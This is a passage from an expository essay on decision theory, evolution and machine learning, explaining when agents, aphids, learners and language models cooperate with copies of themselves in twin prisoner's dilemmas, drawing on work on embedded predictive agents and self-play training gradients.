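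The inclusive calculation leaves out what the partner will do. An aphid that followed it would behave like the CDT agent that cares about its clone, with the weight w on its partner's payoff set equal to r. An aphid that followed the direct calculation would behave like a selfish EDT agent, which treats its own helping as evidence that its partner will help too. In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, Martens uses the resemblance between inclusive fitness and CDT to argue that the two approaches differ in more than bookkeeping, even though they are mathematically equivalent. On his account, only the inclusive approach separates the causes unambiguously. The worry about the direct approach is that an aphid's direct fitness mixes the effect of its own helping with the effect of its partner's, and which of them caused what can't be told from the correlation between them.

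The two descriptions predict the same behaviour as long as costs and benefits add up, but they can predict different behaviour when the value of an act depends on the partner's act. Skyrms gives an example with clones. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, but a lone defector gets 7 and leaves its partner with 1. In 1971, Hamilton had suggested a shortcut for such games, which is to add the partner's payoff, multiplied by relatedness, to one's own. For clones relatedness is 1, so the totals are 6 if both cooperate, 8 if one does and 4 if neither does. A player maximising these totals would defect against a cooperator and cooperate against a defector, which suggests that evolution should produce a mixture of the two types. Skyrms points out that this must be wrong, because if each type always meets its own type, cooperators get 3 and defectors get 2, so cooperation takes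 over.

Okasha and Martens work out the general case. They start from the philosopher Elliott Sober's "heuristic of personification", the idea that selection favours a trait exactly when a rational individual pursuing its own fitness would choose it. They then look for a payoff function that would lead rational players to equilibria matching the outcomes of evolution.

An organism's own payoff won't do, because rational players would then always defect, and altruism does sometimes evolve. Adding r times the partner's payoff works when costs and benefits add up, but fails in general when they don't. A function that the biologist Alan Grafen proposed in 1979 works in both cases. It is

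r × (payoff if the partner had made the same move) + (1 − r) × (payoff given the partner's actual move).

A selfish player would value its options in this way if it thought its partner had a chance r of being its copy. In Skyrms's example r is 1, so the second term vanishes and the player compares 3 with 2. Where the two descriptions disagree, the organisms in this model look more like selfish players who allow for facing themselves than like causal reasoners who care about their kin.

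This result is suggestive, but it rests on a simple model in which organisms interact in pairs and r stays constant as the population evolves. Okasha and Martens leave open whether Grafen's function would still work with several partners or more realistic genetics, and they stress that it is not the only function that fits.

### Doing what has worked before

A single learner can do something similar to evolution within its lifetime. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considers a simple learning procedure often called the law of effect. When the learner faces a Newcomb-like problem, it takes the action that was followed by high rewards in past problems with a similar structure. Oesterheld shows that this learner ends up following EDT.

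He calls the proof trivial, and the idea behind it is simple. The average reward that has followed an act estimates the expected reward given that act, which is the quantity EDT maximises. CDT instead uses the reward each act would yield with the partner's move held fixed, which a record of acts and rewards does not contain. A learner that has played many rounds against a partner that matches its move 90% of the time will find that cooperating has brought a higher average reward, so it will cooperate even if it does not know that it has a partner.

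The argument works only if the learner has tried both acts and its choices in those trials were as strongly correlated with its partner's as they are now. Copies can easily fail the second condition. Suppose two copies usually cooperate, but each defects at random one time in twenty, independently of the other, to see what happens. When one defects, the other still cooperates 95% of the time, so defecting averages 1.9. Cooperating averages 0.9, so both copies learn to defect. If they had drawn their random numbers from a shared source, they would have defected together, and defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating 1.

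The learner follows EDT in both cases, but it follows EDT for the correlation in its record. With independent experiments that correlation is zero, even though the two copies run the same program. (Similar issues arise for the learning algorithms that Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study, and for gradients when several players share parameters.)

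It is also unclear which past problems count as having a similar structure. Schwarz objects that arguments from an act's record in repeated trials overgeneralise, and points to a betting case about the Yankees. In the standard version, the Yankees win nine games in ten. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, while a bet on their opponents wins 2 or loses 1. Before betting, the gambler hears from an infallible source whether the coming bet will win.

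Backing the Yankees' opponents pays more if the bet will win and costs less if it will lose, so EDT always recommends it. A gambler who follows that recommendation loses 0.7 per game on average, while one who always backs the Yankees gains 0.7. A learner who sorts past games by what the source announced will learn EDT's losing bet, but one who pools all the games will learn to back the Yankees. The law of effect therefore leads to EDT only if the learner sorts its experience by everything it knew when it chose.

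### When an overseer does the scoring

The learner in that argument sees how well it has done, but other learners depend on an overseer, either a person or a program, to score what they do. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks which decision theory describes such an agent. The overseer scores each act by estimating how good the resulting state of the world is, and the agent picks the act with the highest expected score. The decision theory the agent uses to choose may conflict with the one the overseer uses to score, and which of them prevails depends on what the overseer sees.

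Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time and the overseer sees how much money the agent has made. The overseer's decision theory then makes no difference, because the amount is known. The agent tries to maximise the money according to its own decision theory, so an EDT agent leaves the thousand dollars and a CDT agent takes it.

In a second version, the money goes into a hidden investment and the overseer sees only the agent's choice. An overseer who uses EDT scores leaving the thousand at 900,000 and taking it at 101,000. An overseer who uses CDT scores taking it higher by 1,000. The agent's choice directly causes the score, so both CDT and EDT agents choose whichever option the overseer scores higher.

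Once the agent has acted, an overseer who believes in CDT agrees that the choice is evidence about how much money there is, so the most accurate score is the one EDT gives. But an agent that expects accurate scores will choose as EDT recommends, which the overseer considers a mistake. The overseer must either give scores that misstate how well the agent has done or accept an agent that, in the overseer's view, reasons wrongly.

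Oesterheld leaves logical dependence between copies out of his formal model because ordinary causal graphs cannot represent it. He suggests that one could add a node for the output of the copies' shared algorithm, and he expects the results to carry over. If they do, the twin prisoner's dilemma works like the second version of Newcomb's problem whenever the overseer sees only the agent's own move. An EDT overseer who knows that the twin matches 90% of the time will give cooperating the higher score. An agent trained on these scores will learn to cooperate, even if it doesn't know that another player exists. If the matching rate drops to 70%, defecting will score higher, and further training will teach the agent to defect. This account of training goes beyond the paper, which assumes that the agent already has a model of its world and does not discuss how it learns. In this arrangement, the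 overseer has an explicit model of the dependence and the agent doesn't.

### Who responds to the correlation?

The main objection to this view is that in each of these cases the process that selects the agent responds to the correlation, while the agent only inherits a habit. Skyrms comes close to saying this when he writes that in evolutionary game theory "the real players are the strategies", which persist while individuals come and go.

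Suppose that 90% of the aphids help, and that strangers begin to move between galls, so that r drops from 0.6 to 0.4. Selection then favours not helping, and after about 33 generations only 10% still help, although no aphid has changed its behaviour. An agent that acts on dependence should stop cooperating when the dependence weakens enough. The population passes that test, though slowly, but none of the individual aphids do.

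A defender of the view can accept all this and still point out that the population of aphids has no model either. Nothing in it represents r, but helping becomes more or less common depending on which side of the threshold r is on. A process can therefore respond to a correlation without representing it, and anyone who insists that a model is necessary has to explain why individuals are different.

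The defender can also point out that the calculating agent compares a with b because evolution, training or a designer gave it the disposition to do so, and that selection can favour this disposition just as it favours helping. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) models such a case. Selection acts on how players reason, and their reasoning then produces their moves. Predictors meet other players at random and can predict their choices by observing their type. One type follows what Albert and Heiner call the Backtracking Principle, taking its own predictability into account when it calculates expected utilities, while the other ignores its predictability.

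The backtrackers leave the thousand dollars and the others take it. Evolution favours the backtrackers as long as the predictors can read a player's type. Albert and Heiner show that this requires no unusual assumptions about causation, such as a choice affecting an earlier prediction, because a player's type can influence both.

If selection also produced the calculating agent's way of reasoning, then that agent is following a habit too. It does not check that comparing a with b is the right thing to do, and if it did, the check would rely on another rule that it had not checked. So the objection cannot be that the habitual agent's disposition came from outside, because every agent's dispositions did.

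But the two inherited dispositions still respond to different things. If a backtracker learns that a particular predictor is tossing a coin, its calculation should favour taking the thousand in that case, without any further selection. An aphid cannot use the corresponding information about its partner. The defender's reply therefore shows that selection can produce reasoning, but not that the aphid's habit is reasoning.

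The learner that repeats what has worked before falls between the two, because it adjusts within its own lifetime but usually only after some bad results. Against a partner that matches 70% of the time, it will have learned to defect. The averages in its record depend on both the correlation and the payoffs, and it can't separate them. If the gift rises from 2 to 4, it will keep defecting until enough new trials have shown that cooperating now averages 1.8 and defecting 1.2. The calculating agent would switch as soon as it heard about the new payoffs.

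## The view that jointly predicting oneself and others is enough

A third view, between these two, is that something inside the agent must represent the dependence, but it need not be a separate belief about how similar the partner is. Suppose an agent learns to predict everything around it, including its own moves. If it has come to expect its moves and its partner's to match, its forecast will depend on whether it starts from "I cooperate" or from "I defect". The agent can compare the two forecasts and choose the move with the better one, without asking whether its partner is a copy.

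In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a mathematical theory of ideal agents. They also have language models in mind, because a model that learns to predict the next piece of text can learn to predict its own outputs along with everything else.

### Beliefs about whole universes

In most work on reinforcement learning, an agent treats its policy, which is its rule for choosing acts, as separate from the environment it is learning about. Meulemans and colleagues call such an agent *decoupled*. Their alternative, the *embedded* agent, holds beliefs about *universes*. A universe combines a policy for the agent with an environment, which includes any other agents, so it gives probabilities for both the agent's acts and its observations.

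The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it spreads its belief over many. Its forecast is a mixture, an average of their forecasts weighted by how much it believes each one. It revises the weights twice each round. When it acts, it shifts belief towards the universes that made the act likely, and when it sees the result, towards those that made the result likely. A decoupled agent makes only the second revision to its beliefs about the environment.

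Four universes are enough for the twins, one for each combination of moves. Suppose the agent starts with these beliefs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Agent defects** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Within each universe, neither move affects the other. But when the agent supposes that it cooperates, it rules out the bottom row. The top row must then sum to 1, so the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability 0.9. If it supposes that it defects, it expects its partner to cooperate with probability 0.1. These are the same probabilities as for a partner that makes the same move nine times in ten, so cooperating is worth 0.8, defecting is worth 0.2, and the agent cooperates.

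If every cell instead contains 0.25, the agent still thinks each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, but its own move no longer carries information about its partner's. Cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth 1, so it defects.

This is EDT, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 in the first case. Meulemans and colleagues take their version from *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015), which adapts both theories to agents that act and observe repeatedly. In that paper's model, a hidden state of the world can influence both what the agent does and what it sees. An evidential agent revises its beliefs about the hidden state when it supposes that it takes an action, while a causal agent does not.

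With repeated choices, EDT splits into two theories, depending on whether the agent treats only its next act as evidence or its whole plan. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If the agent doesn't, it may later meet a kitten. An agent that treats its whole plan as evidence notices that it would not pet the kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that treats only its next act as evidence can't draw that conclusion, so it pays. CDT doesn't split, because a causal agent doesn't treat its own acts as evidence.

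Meulemans and colleagues chose the next-act version partly because it makes possible ways of reaching cooperation that CDT rules out, and partly because existing predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions.

Everitt and colleagues admitted that their formalism disregards the logical connection between two copies, since that connection isn't causal and their graphs can't represent it. Meulemans and colleagues represent the connection in the agent's beliefs rather than in a graph, by having the agent give more weight to universes in which copies match. They argue that this captures the main intuitions behind functional decision theory (FDT) without asking what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave a different output.

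That seems right for copies, but not for the cousin who shares a family temperament and reasons quite differently. A good joint predictor would learn that the cousins' moves tend to match, so its table would look much like the one above and it would cooperate where FDT defects. Meulemans and colleagues' own account of the coupling suggests this result, since they trace it to common causes, such as shared genes or a shared base model.

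### Coupled and decoupled beliefs

Meulemans and colleagues measure how strongly an agent's beliefs tie its policy to its environment. Write w(π, ν) for the prior probability of the universe that combines policy π with environment ν, and w(π) and w(ν) for the prior probabilities of each on its own. The *degree of functional similarity* in that universe is

S = log [ w(π, ν) / ( w(π) × w(ν) ) ].

S is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. In the first table, each move has probability 0.5 on its own, so S is log(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits, in a universe where the moves match, and log(0.05/0.25), or about −2.3 bits, in a universe where they differ. The average of S, weighted by the agent's beliefs, is 0.53 bits. If S is zero in every universe, as it is when each cell contains 0.25, the beliefs are *decoupled*. Otherwise they are *coupled*.

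The name "functional similarity" slightly overstates what S measures. According to a footnote in the paper, S measures how coupled the beliefs are, whatever the reason, and an agent's beliefs could tie its policy to an environment that is nothing like the agent. The average also doesn't show whether the tie is positive or negative. If we swap the columns of the first table, so that the agent expects its partner to do the opposite, the average is still 0.53 bits, but cooperating is now worth −0.8 and defecting 1.8. An agent therefore couldn't choose between them from its average functional similarity alone, but it could from the two conditional forecasts.

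One of their results is that an embedded agent with decoupled beliefs behaves exactly like a decoupled agent. Everything new in the theory therefore comes from the coupling, and predicting oneself is not enough. An earlier design, Self-AIXI, also predicts its own moves, but it keeps separate beliefs about its policy and its environment, and observing its own action changes only its beliefs about its policy. Two such agents could predict themselves and each other accurately and still defect. When embedded agents with decoupled beliefs play a repeated game, they end up close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

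Coupled beliefs can also improve prediction, apart from their effect on choice. Suppose both twins cooperate. An agent using the first table gave that outcome a probability of 0.45, and an agent with 0.25 in every cell gave it 0.25. Under a standard penalty for forecasts, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the first agent's penalty is 1.15 bits and the second's is 2 bits. The difference of 0.85 bits is the functional similarity of that universe. If the moves had differed, the coupled agent would have done worse, with a penalty of 4.3 bits against 2. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, averaged over universes weighted by the agent's prior beliefs, coupled beliefs predict at least as well as the decoupled beliefs derived from them.

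This suggests that coupling could arise in training without any reward for cooperation. A system trained only to predict games between copies would lower its penalty by learning that the moves match, provided the games included both cooperation and defection. Whether it then cooperated would depend on how it used its forecasts.

### Working out that the partner is a copy

The table above assumes that the agent expects the moves to match. Meulemans and colleagues also give an example in which the agents learn to expect this as they play. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round, so neither has reason to build a reputation or fear retaliation. The payoffs are those used here with 1 added to each.

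Neither agent knows that its partner is identical. Each gives prior probability α to the hypothesis that the partner runs the same policy as itself, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the partner's policy is an independent draw from the same pool. Let m be the prior probability that a policy from the pool would defect in every round so far, if its partner did too. If the partner is a copy, a run of mutual defection requires only one policy of that kind, which has probability m. If the partner is independent, it requires two, which has probability m². The agent's belief that it faces a copy therefore becomes

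p = α / ( α + (1 − α) m ).

Only a copy's next move will vary with the agent's, so p is also r, and the agent cooperates once p exceeds one half.

Suppose α is 0.2, and that m falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over the first three rounds.

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Belief that the partner is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
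| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

After three rounds of defecting on each other, both agents switch to cooperation in the same round, because their matching defections are evidence that they are copies. They never switch back, because each further match adds to that evidence.

This depends on the prior. If policies that keep defecting forever had a weight of 0.3 in the pool, m could never fall below 0.3, p would never rise above 0.45, and the same two agents would defect in every round. Meulemans and colleagues present the two outcomes as equally rational given the agents' beliefs.

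The agent need not store p, even though p looks like a separate belief about similarity in the example. An agent that is 80% sure its partner is a copy, and thinks either move equally likely, gives probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45 to both cooperating and 0.05 to each mixed outcome, which is the table we began with. Another agent might have the same table because it has seen many games in which the players' moves matched, with no idea why they matched. Both agents make the same calculation and cooperate.

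The two agents may differ when their situation changes. If each is told that a machine playing a recorded move has replaced its partner, the agent that believed its partner was a copy can infer that its own move is no longer evidence of the other move. The other agent can infer this only if the universes it considers include some in which a partner is replaced and the moves stop matching. In that case, the announcement shifts its belief towards those universes, its prediction of the other move stops depending on its own, and it defects. If it has only the four-cell table, the announcement changes nothing. Whether a joint predictor passes the replacement test therefore depends on how much of the world it predicts jointly.

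The table counts as an explicit model of dependence, because it links the two moves and the agent deliberates with it. The disagreement with the strict view is therefore smaller than it first looks. Defenders of the strict view who rely on EDT need only a and b, which the table supplies. Those who rely on FDT will want the agent to represent the shared procedure, and the table doesn't do that.

### Why simple universes contain copies

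If coupling depends on the prior, we need a reason to expect one prior over another. Meulemans and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor in the form of the *Solomonoff prior*, which treats each universe as a program and halves its weight for every extra bit needed to describe it.

Suppose that describing one agent takes 100 bits. Describing two unrelated agents then takes about 200 bits, but describing two copies takes perhaps 110, because it only adds a short instruction to run the program twice. The universe with copies therefore gets a weight of about 2⁻¹¹⁰, whereas multiplying the two agents' separate weights would give 2⁻²⁰⁰. This difference is a functional similarity of about 90 bits, and the agent can account for it without being told that copies are common.

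Meulemans and colleagues prove that the Solomonoff prior is coupled whichever universal programming language one uses to measure length, as long as there are at least two possible acts and two possible observations. They also prove that the coupling can be arbitrarily strong, meaning that for any number of bits, some policy and environment have a functional similarity greater than that. They do this by building a policy and an environment around the same long piece of program, so that describing both takes hardly more code than describing one.

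The theorem is a good reply to the claim that coupled beliefs are an arbitrary addition to rational prediction. It shows that some pairs are strongly coupled, but it does not identify them or establish that r will exceed one half in any particular game. It therefore does not show that a rational agent will cooperate with its twin. The paper also notes that a prior can be very coupled and still make exactly the same predictions as its decoupled counterpart.

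Shared program length is also a rough guide to shared behaviour. The inverted copy discussed earlier, which runs the agent's procedure and then does the opposite, takes only a few more bits to describe than a true copy. An agent whose prior makes it nearly certain that its partner shares its program is therefore a good deal less certain that the partner will make the same move. If the inversion takes three bits, and the agent ignores every other kind of partner, true copies get eight times the weight of inverted ones. Then r is 8/9 − 1/9, or about 0.78, and the agent still cooperates.

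### Remaining unsure of oneself

Like any agent that follows EDT, an embedded agent can't be certain of its own move, or it would have no other moves to compare it with. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a *grain of uncertainty*: the agent's mixture must give every act some probability after every possible history. This is easy to satisfy, since it is enough for the mixture to include one universe in which everything happens at random. Everitt and colleagues impose a similar condition.

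That makes the comparison possible, but it may still favour defection. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.99 to a universe where both twins cooperate and 0.01 to one where each tosses a fair coin to decide. If the agent defects, it must be in the coin-tossing universe, where its partner cooperates half the time, so defecting is worth 1. Cooperating is worth about 0.995, because there is a small chance that the partner's coin came up "defect". The agent therefore defects, even though it was almost sure it would cooperate.

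If half of that last hundredth of the agent's belief is moved to a universe where both twins defect, that universe becomes the most likely one given that the agent defects. The partner then cooperates with probability only 1/6 if the agent defects, so defecting has an expected value of 0.33 and the agent cooperates by a wide margin. The agent's choice therefore depends on how it spreads one hundredth of its belief over actions it does not expect to take.

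A predictor that has only seen copies defect by accident, one at a time, has the same problem as the copies that experimented independently. The problem also gets worse as the agent learns more about itself, which is the starting point of the tickle defence of EDT.

Meulemans and colleagues have to handle complete certainty, because agents that play long enough become certain of what they will do. They treat certainty as the limit of beliefs that are slightly less certain. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 − ε to both cooperating and ε to both defecting. However small ε is, supposing defection means supposing that both defect, so the agent keeps that expectation in the limit as ε shrinks to zero. If ε instead goes to the outcome in which only the agent defects, the limit is still certainty that both cooperate, but supposing defection now means expecting a payoff of 2. The agent's beliefs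 about what will happen don't determine which way of assigning ε it should use.

### Equilibrium for embedded agents

The paper builds this choice into its replacement for the Nash equilibrium, the *embedded equilibrium*. All the players share a distribution over possible universes and use it to judge acts that their policies never take. Each policy must be the best available when judged this way. If the distribution holds the other players' policies fixed, every Nash equilibrium qualifies. If it allows only universes in which the twins match, mutual cooperation qualifies, although it is never a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

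In an embedded equilibrium, a player can expect the others' moves to change along with its own. In the older *correlated equilibrium*, players base their moves on signals from a common source, so their moves can match, but a player considering whether to ignore its signal assumes that the others will still follow theirs.

The shared distribution comes from outside the agents. Meulemans and colleagues mention that genetic kinship might set it in nature, and that a designer might set it by requiring agents to train only against themselves. So the concept describes what is stable once we have decided which departures are possible. Someone who thinks a twin's move should be held fixed will choose another distribution and get defection.

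A weaker concept, the *subjective* embedded equilibrium, lets each player have its own beliefs, as long as nothing it observes contradicts them. In repeated games where everyone sees every move, embedded agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if each gives some weight to the universe it is actually in. If they also share a mixture, they approach the stronger embedded equilibrium.

Outside that setting, when agents must also learn what their actions will earn them, the subjective concept rules out almost nothing. Any set of deterministic policies is provably an equilibrium for some set of beliefs, so cooperating with a copy can be rational given an agent's beliefs, but so can almost any other policy. For example, an agent may believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be disastrous, and because it never departs, it never tests that belief. Embedded agents may be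 especially prone to this, because they can take having departed as a sign that they live in a bad universe.

### A causal agent that plays the same way

An embedded agent chooses its act using only its forecasts of what it will observe given each act. We can copy these forecasts into a decoupled agent as its only hypothesis about how the environment works. For the twins, the hypothesis would be that cooperating makes the partner cooperate with probability 0.9 and defecting makes it cooperate with probability 0.1. A causal agent that believes this calculates 0.8 and 0.2, as the embedded agent did, and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues remark that such a decoupled counterpart always exists.

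Everitt and colleagues had made a similar point ten years earlier. They showed that one can turn the uncertainty about any model's hidden state into ordinary chance in the environment without changing the probability of any act or observation. Evidential agents then choose as they did before, but the causal agent now makes the same choices as the next-act version of EDT, even where the two used to differ. Everitt and colleagues say it is an open question how a modeller should decide what belongs in the hidden state.

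Meulemans and colleagues also construct a less artificial case. They replace each of the two agents that learn they are copies with a decoupled agent that gives probability α to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. The same evidence raises the probability of this hypothesis, and the new agents start cooperating under the same condition as the original agents. But each new agent cooperates because it falsely thinks its move will cause the other's, while the embedded agents only treat their own moves as evidence of what the other will do.

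Someone who watches two copies cooperate can't tell from the moves alone whether they treat their choices as evidence about each other or falsely believe that their choices influence each other. An agent with the false belief acts on an imaginary causal link that happens to be as strong as the logical dependence, rather than on the dependence itself. To find out which kind of agent we have, we need to look inside it or change its circumstances, for example by telling it that its partner's move has been in a sealed envelope since yesterday. An agent that hoped to influence its partner should then give up that hope, if it is able to revise its beliefs, while the news should make no difference to an agent that treats its move as evidence.

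The agents could also diverge if they explored. One common method of exploration, Thompson sampling, has an agent pick one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to its belief, and act as if it were true. The causal counterpart has only one hypothesis to pick, so it cooperates. An embedded agent that picked a single universe and took the best act in it would defect every time, because within any one universe the partner's move doesn't vary with the agent's. Its cooperation comes entirely from being unsure which universe it is in. (Meulemans and colleagues leave the adaptation of such methods to embedded agents for future work.)

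The equivalence holds between two agents that both model the dependence, one of them incorrectly, because the causal counterpart still has a forecast for each act and compares them. It does not extend to the habitual agent, which has no forecasts to compare. The habitual agent can match either of the other two across a fixed set of situations, as a list of the right moves would, but not once the payoffs change.

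### From ideal agents to language models

The theory predicts that a trained model should be able to cooperate with partners like itself if it predicts its own acts and its surroundings together and plans with those predictions. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that foundation model agents using optimal planning in stylised social dilemmas consistently converged to stable cooperation, where classical game theory predicts mutual defection. (Foundation models are large models trained on broad data, including the language models behind current chatbots.) The paper explains this by the mechanism described above, in which the agent infers whether its partner behaves as it does and, if so, takes its own decision to cooperate as a sign that the partner will cooperate too.

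Planning may account for much of the cooperation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in single-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled. The two findings are compatible, because an agent that infers similarity from behaviour needs some behaviour to observe, and a single game against an unknown partner provides none. Kundu and colleagues remove the need for this inference by telling a model how similar its partner is. A model that simply answers with a move may also never compare what it expects after cooperating with what it expects after defecting.

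Repeated play gives classical agents reasons to cooperate too. A player that cares about later rounds may cooperate to avoid retaliation, without considering whether its partner is similar. The 2025 example excludes this by making the agents indifferent to the future. In an experiment with real models, cooperation is evidence for similarity inference only to the extent that the design rules out both reciprocity and the mistaken belief that one's move influences the partner's.

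The 2025 paper acknowledges that its ideal agents are far from trained networks. An ideal agent begins with beliefs about every possible universe and updates them exactly over one unbroken life. A network adjusts its weights by gradient descent on batches of separate episodes, then makes some further inferences from its current context. Some theoretical work suggests that this approximates Bayesian updating, but the paper describes getting a network to do so reliably from a prior that favours simplicity as an open problem. The paper's guarantees also cover only particular kinds of planning, which do not include a language model's step-by-step reasoning in text.

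No computer can run the ideal agents, and they avoid an endless regress of predicting each other's predictions only because they all consult the same hypothetical oracle, whose answers are already consistent. Any practical version will probably not include the true universe among its hypotheses, and nobody knows how sharply the benefits would then decline.

Current training methods raise a further doubt. According to Meulemans and colleagues, developers usually train a model to predict first, then use it only as a starting point for a policy, which reinforcement learning adjusts towards whatever earned reward in the past. The model may still be able to forecast the result of each possible move. But if reinforcement learning has adjusted its moves directly, the model can choose one without using those forecasts, as the habitual agent does.

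## What self-play and shared parameters teach

The habitual agent cooperates because its training compared whole policies by how well each did against a copy of itself. Many training methods instead compare individual moves while holding the partner's policy fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, that comparison favours defecting, even against an exact copy. So neither self-play nor parameter sharing, in which one set of network weights controls both players, is enough to produce the habitual agent. What a policy learns from playing its copies depends on how the training method assigns credit for the payoffs.

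### Two gradients for one payoff

Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability p′. In the twin game, cooperating costs the agent 1 and the partner's cooperation brings it 2, so the agent's expected payoff is

2p′ − p.

Many training methods change a policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the payoff. That direction depends on how p′ changes with p.

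If p′ stays fixed, raising p lowers the payoff by the same amount. This *one-sided gradient* is −1 for all values of p and p′, so the policy learns to defect. If the partner's policy changes with the agent's, p′ equals p and the payoff is p. This *joint gradient* is +1, so the policy learns to cooperate.

Following the one-sided gradient in self-play reduces a policy's earnings against itself to 0, even though each version does better than the last against the same opponent. Suppose both copies cooperate with probability p = 0.9, so that each earns 0.9. If one copy lowers p to 0.8 while its partner is still at 0.9, it earns 1.0. But the partner is a copy and soon gets the new policy too, and then both earn 0.8. Lowering p to 0.7 again raises earnings only until the partner is updated, and then both earn 0.7.

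The two gradients differ by 2, the payoff the agent gets through the change in its partner. CDT would leave that amount out, while FDT would include it. Here the training method determines whether it is included, and the policy need not represent either option.

### Which methods compute which gradient

In the simplest kind of self-play, the agent trains against a frozen copy of itself, which the trainer replaces from time to time. Each update holds the copy's policy fixed and so follows the one-sided gradient.

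When players share parameters, any change to the weights changes both players at once, but the direction of the change still depends on how the training method calculates it. A policy-gradient method samples a move from each player and makes that move more or less likely according to the reward that followed. If each move gets credit only for that player's own reward, each player's games contribute a gradient of −1, and pooling them gives −2. This leaves out the 2 that each player's cooperation brings the other player. With those benefits included, the effect of the shared weights on the combined payoff is +2.

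A team reward adds that credit. The two payoffs sum to p + p′, so each player's cooperation raises the total by 1 even if the other player's policy stays fixed. The policy therefore learns to cooperate, but it would learn the same thing with any partner, copy or not. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* discusses a suggestion that rewarding a policy when its other instances do well is an "EDT-ish" way to assign credit. Mallen replies that pooling the reward changes the incentives, not the decision theory, since an agent using CDT would also cooperate for a team reward. That seems right for this game.

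The third option is to score a whole policy by how well it does against itself. Evolution strategies, one family of such methods, add random noise to the weights, test each altered policy, and move the weights towards those that scored well. If both players in a test carry the same noise, a change that makes them cooperate more raises the score, and training follows the joint gradient. If they carry different noise, an altered policy scores better by defecting against the others. So even this method produces cooperation only when the trainer pairs each candidate with its exact copy, much as evolution favours helpers only when they tend to meet other helpers.

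| Training method | Gradient with a copy | Gradient with an unrelated partner |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward, frozen copy | −1 | −1 |
| Own reward, shared parameters, independent random draws | −1 per player | −1 |
| Team reward | +1 per player | +1 |
| Whole policy scored against itself | +1 | −1, if scored against that partner instead |

Only the last method in the table produces cooperation that depends on the partner being a copy. The resulting policy may still be a plain habit, since the scoring already accounted for the partner being a copy.

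### When the partner moves part of the way

*Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* describes cases between the two gradients. Each player in the post has a belief about how far the partner's probability of cooperating moves when the player's own probability moves. If a shift of 1 in the agent's policy moves the partner's by k, the agent's payoff changes by 2k − 1. Cooperation therefore grows when k exceeds 1/2. The one-sided gradient is the case k = 0, and the joint gradient is the case k = 1. (The post's payoffs are those of the twin game with 1 added to each, which leaves the threshold where it is.)

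In the post, k describes what players believe, but it can also describe a training set-up. Suppose a trainer scores each altered policy over many games, with a share k against the altered policy itself and the rest against an older, frozen version. The average gradient is again 2k − 1. The policy learns to defect if 40% of its games are against itself and to cooperate if 60% are. This is the same condition as 2r > 1, but it depends on the training schedule instead of the agent's belief.

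In the post's second example, k shrinks as the two players become less alike. The first player takes k to be 1 minus the square of the difference between their probabilities of cooperating, and the second takes it to be 1 minus the difference. There are three equilibria. In one, both players always cooperate. In another, the first always cooperates and the second cooperates half the time. In the third, the first cooperates with probability of about 0.71 and the second always defects. With the payoffs used here, the first then loses 0.71 a game and the second gains 1.41.

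If the players adjust gradually, the outcome depends on where they start, and this kind of coupling helps agents that are already alike. A pair that begins at 0.5 and 0.4 climbs to full cooperation, while one that begins at 0.9 and 0.1 drifts to the third equilibrium, because by the time the second player always defects, the two are too different for that player to expect much from cooperating.

### Why two samples from one policy are independent

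If two copies run the same policy, one copy's cooperation should be evidence that the other will cooperate too. The one-sided gradient may seem to overlook this evidence.

Mallen explains why training does not pick this up with the example of a policy that cooperates 90% of the time. Given a fixed policy, each copy makes its own random draw, so the partner cooperates 90% of the time whichever move the agent makes. Cooperating therefore earns 0.8 on average and defecting earns 1.8, so training reinforces defecting, as it did for the copies that experimented independently. One copy's move is evidence about the other's only for someone who doesn't know the policy, and every game in the batch uses the same policy.

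The result reverses if the copies share their random draws. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this point about reinforcement learning, but grants that copies don't share draws in ordinary training. If the copies share their draws in a fraction c of the games, the average advantage of cooperating is 2c − 1, which is positive when c exceeds 1/2.

Removing the randomness altogether can have the same effect, provided the learner still tries both actions. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, study this with *bandit algorithms*, which choose actions based on the average reward each has earned so far. Their bandits have no information about the payoffs or the existence of another player. Two identical bandits with no randomness choose the same action in every round, so cooperating always earns each a higher reward.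 Douglas and colleagues prove that such pairs always end up cooperating. If the bandits instead keep exploring at random at a constant rate, usually taking the action with the better average, they never learn to cooperate in the long run.

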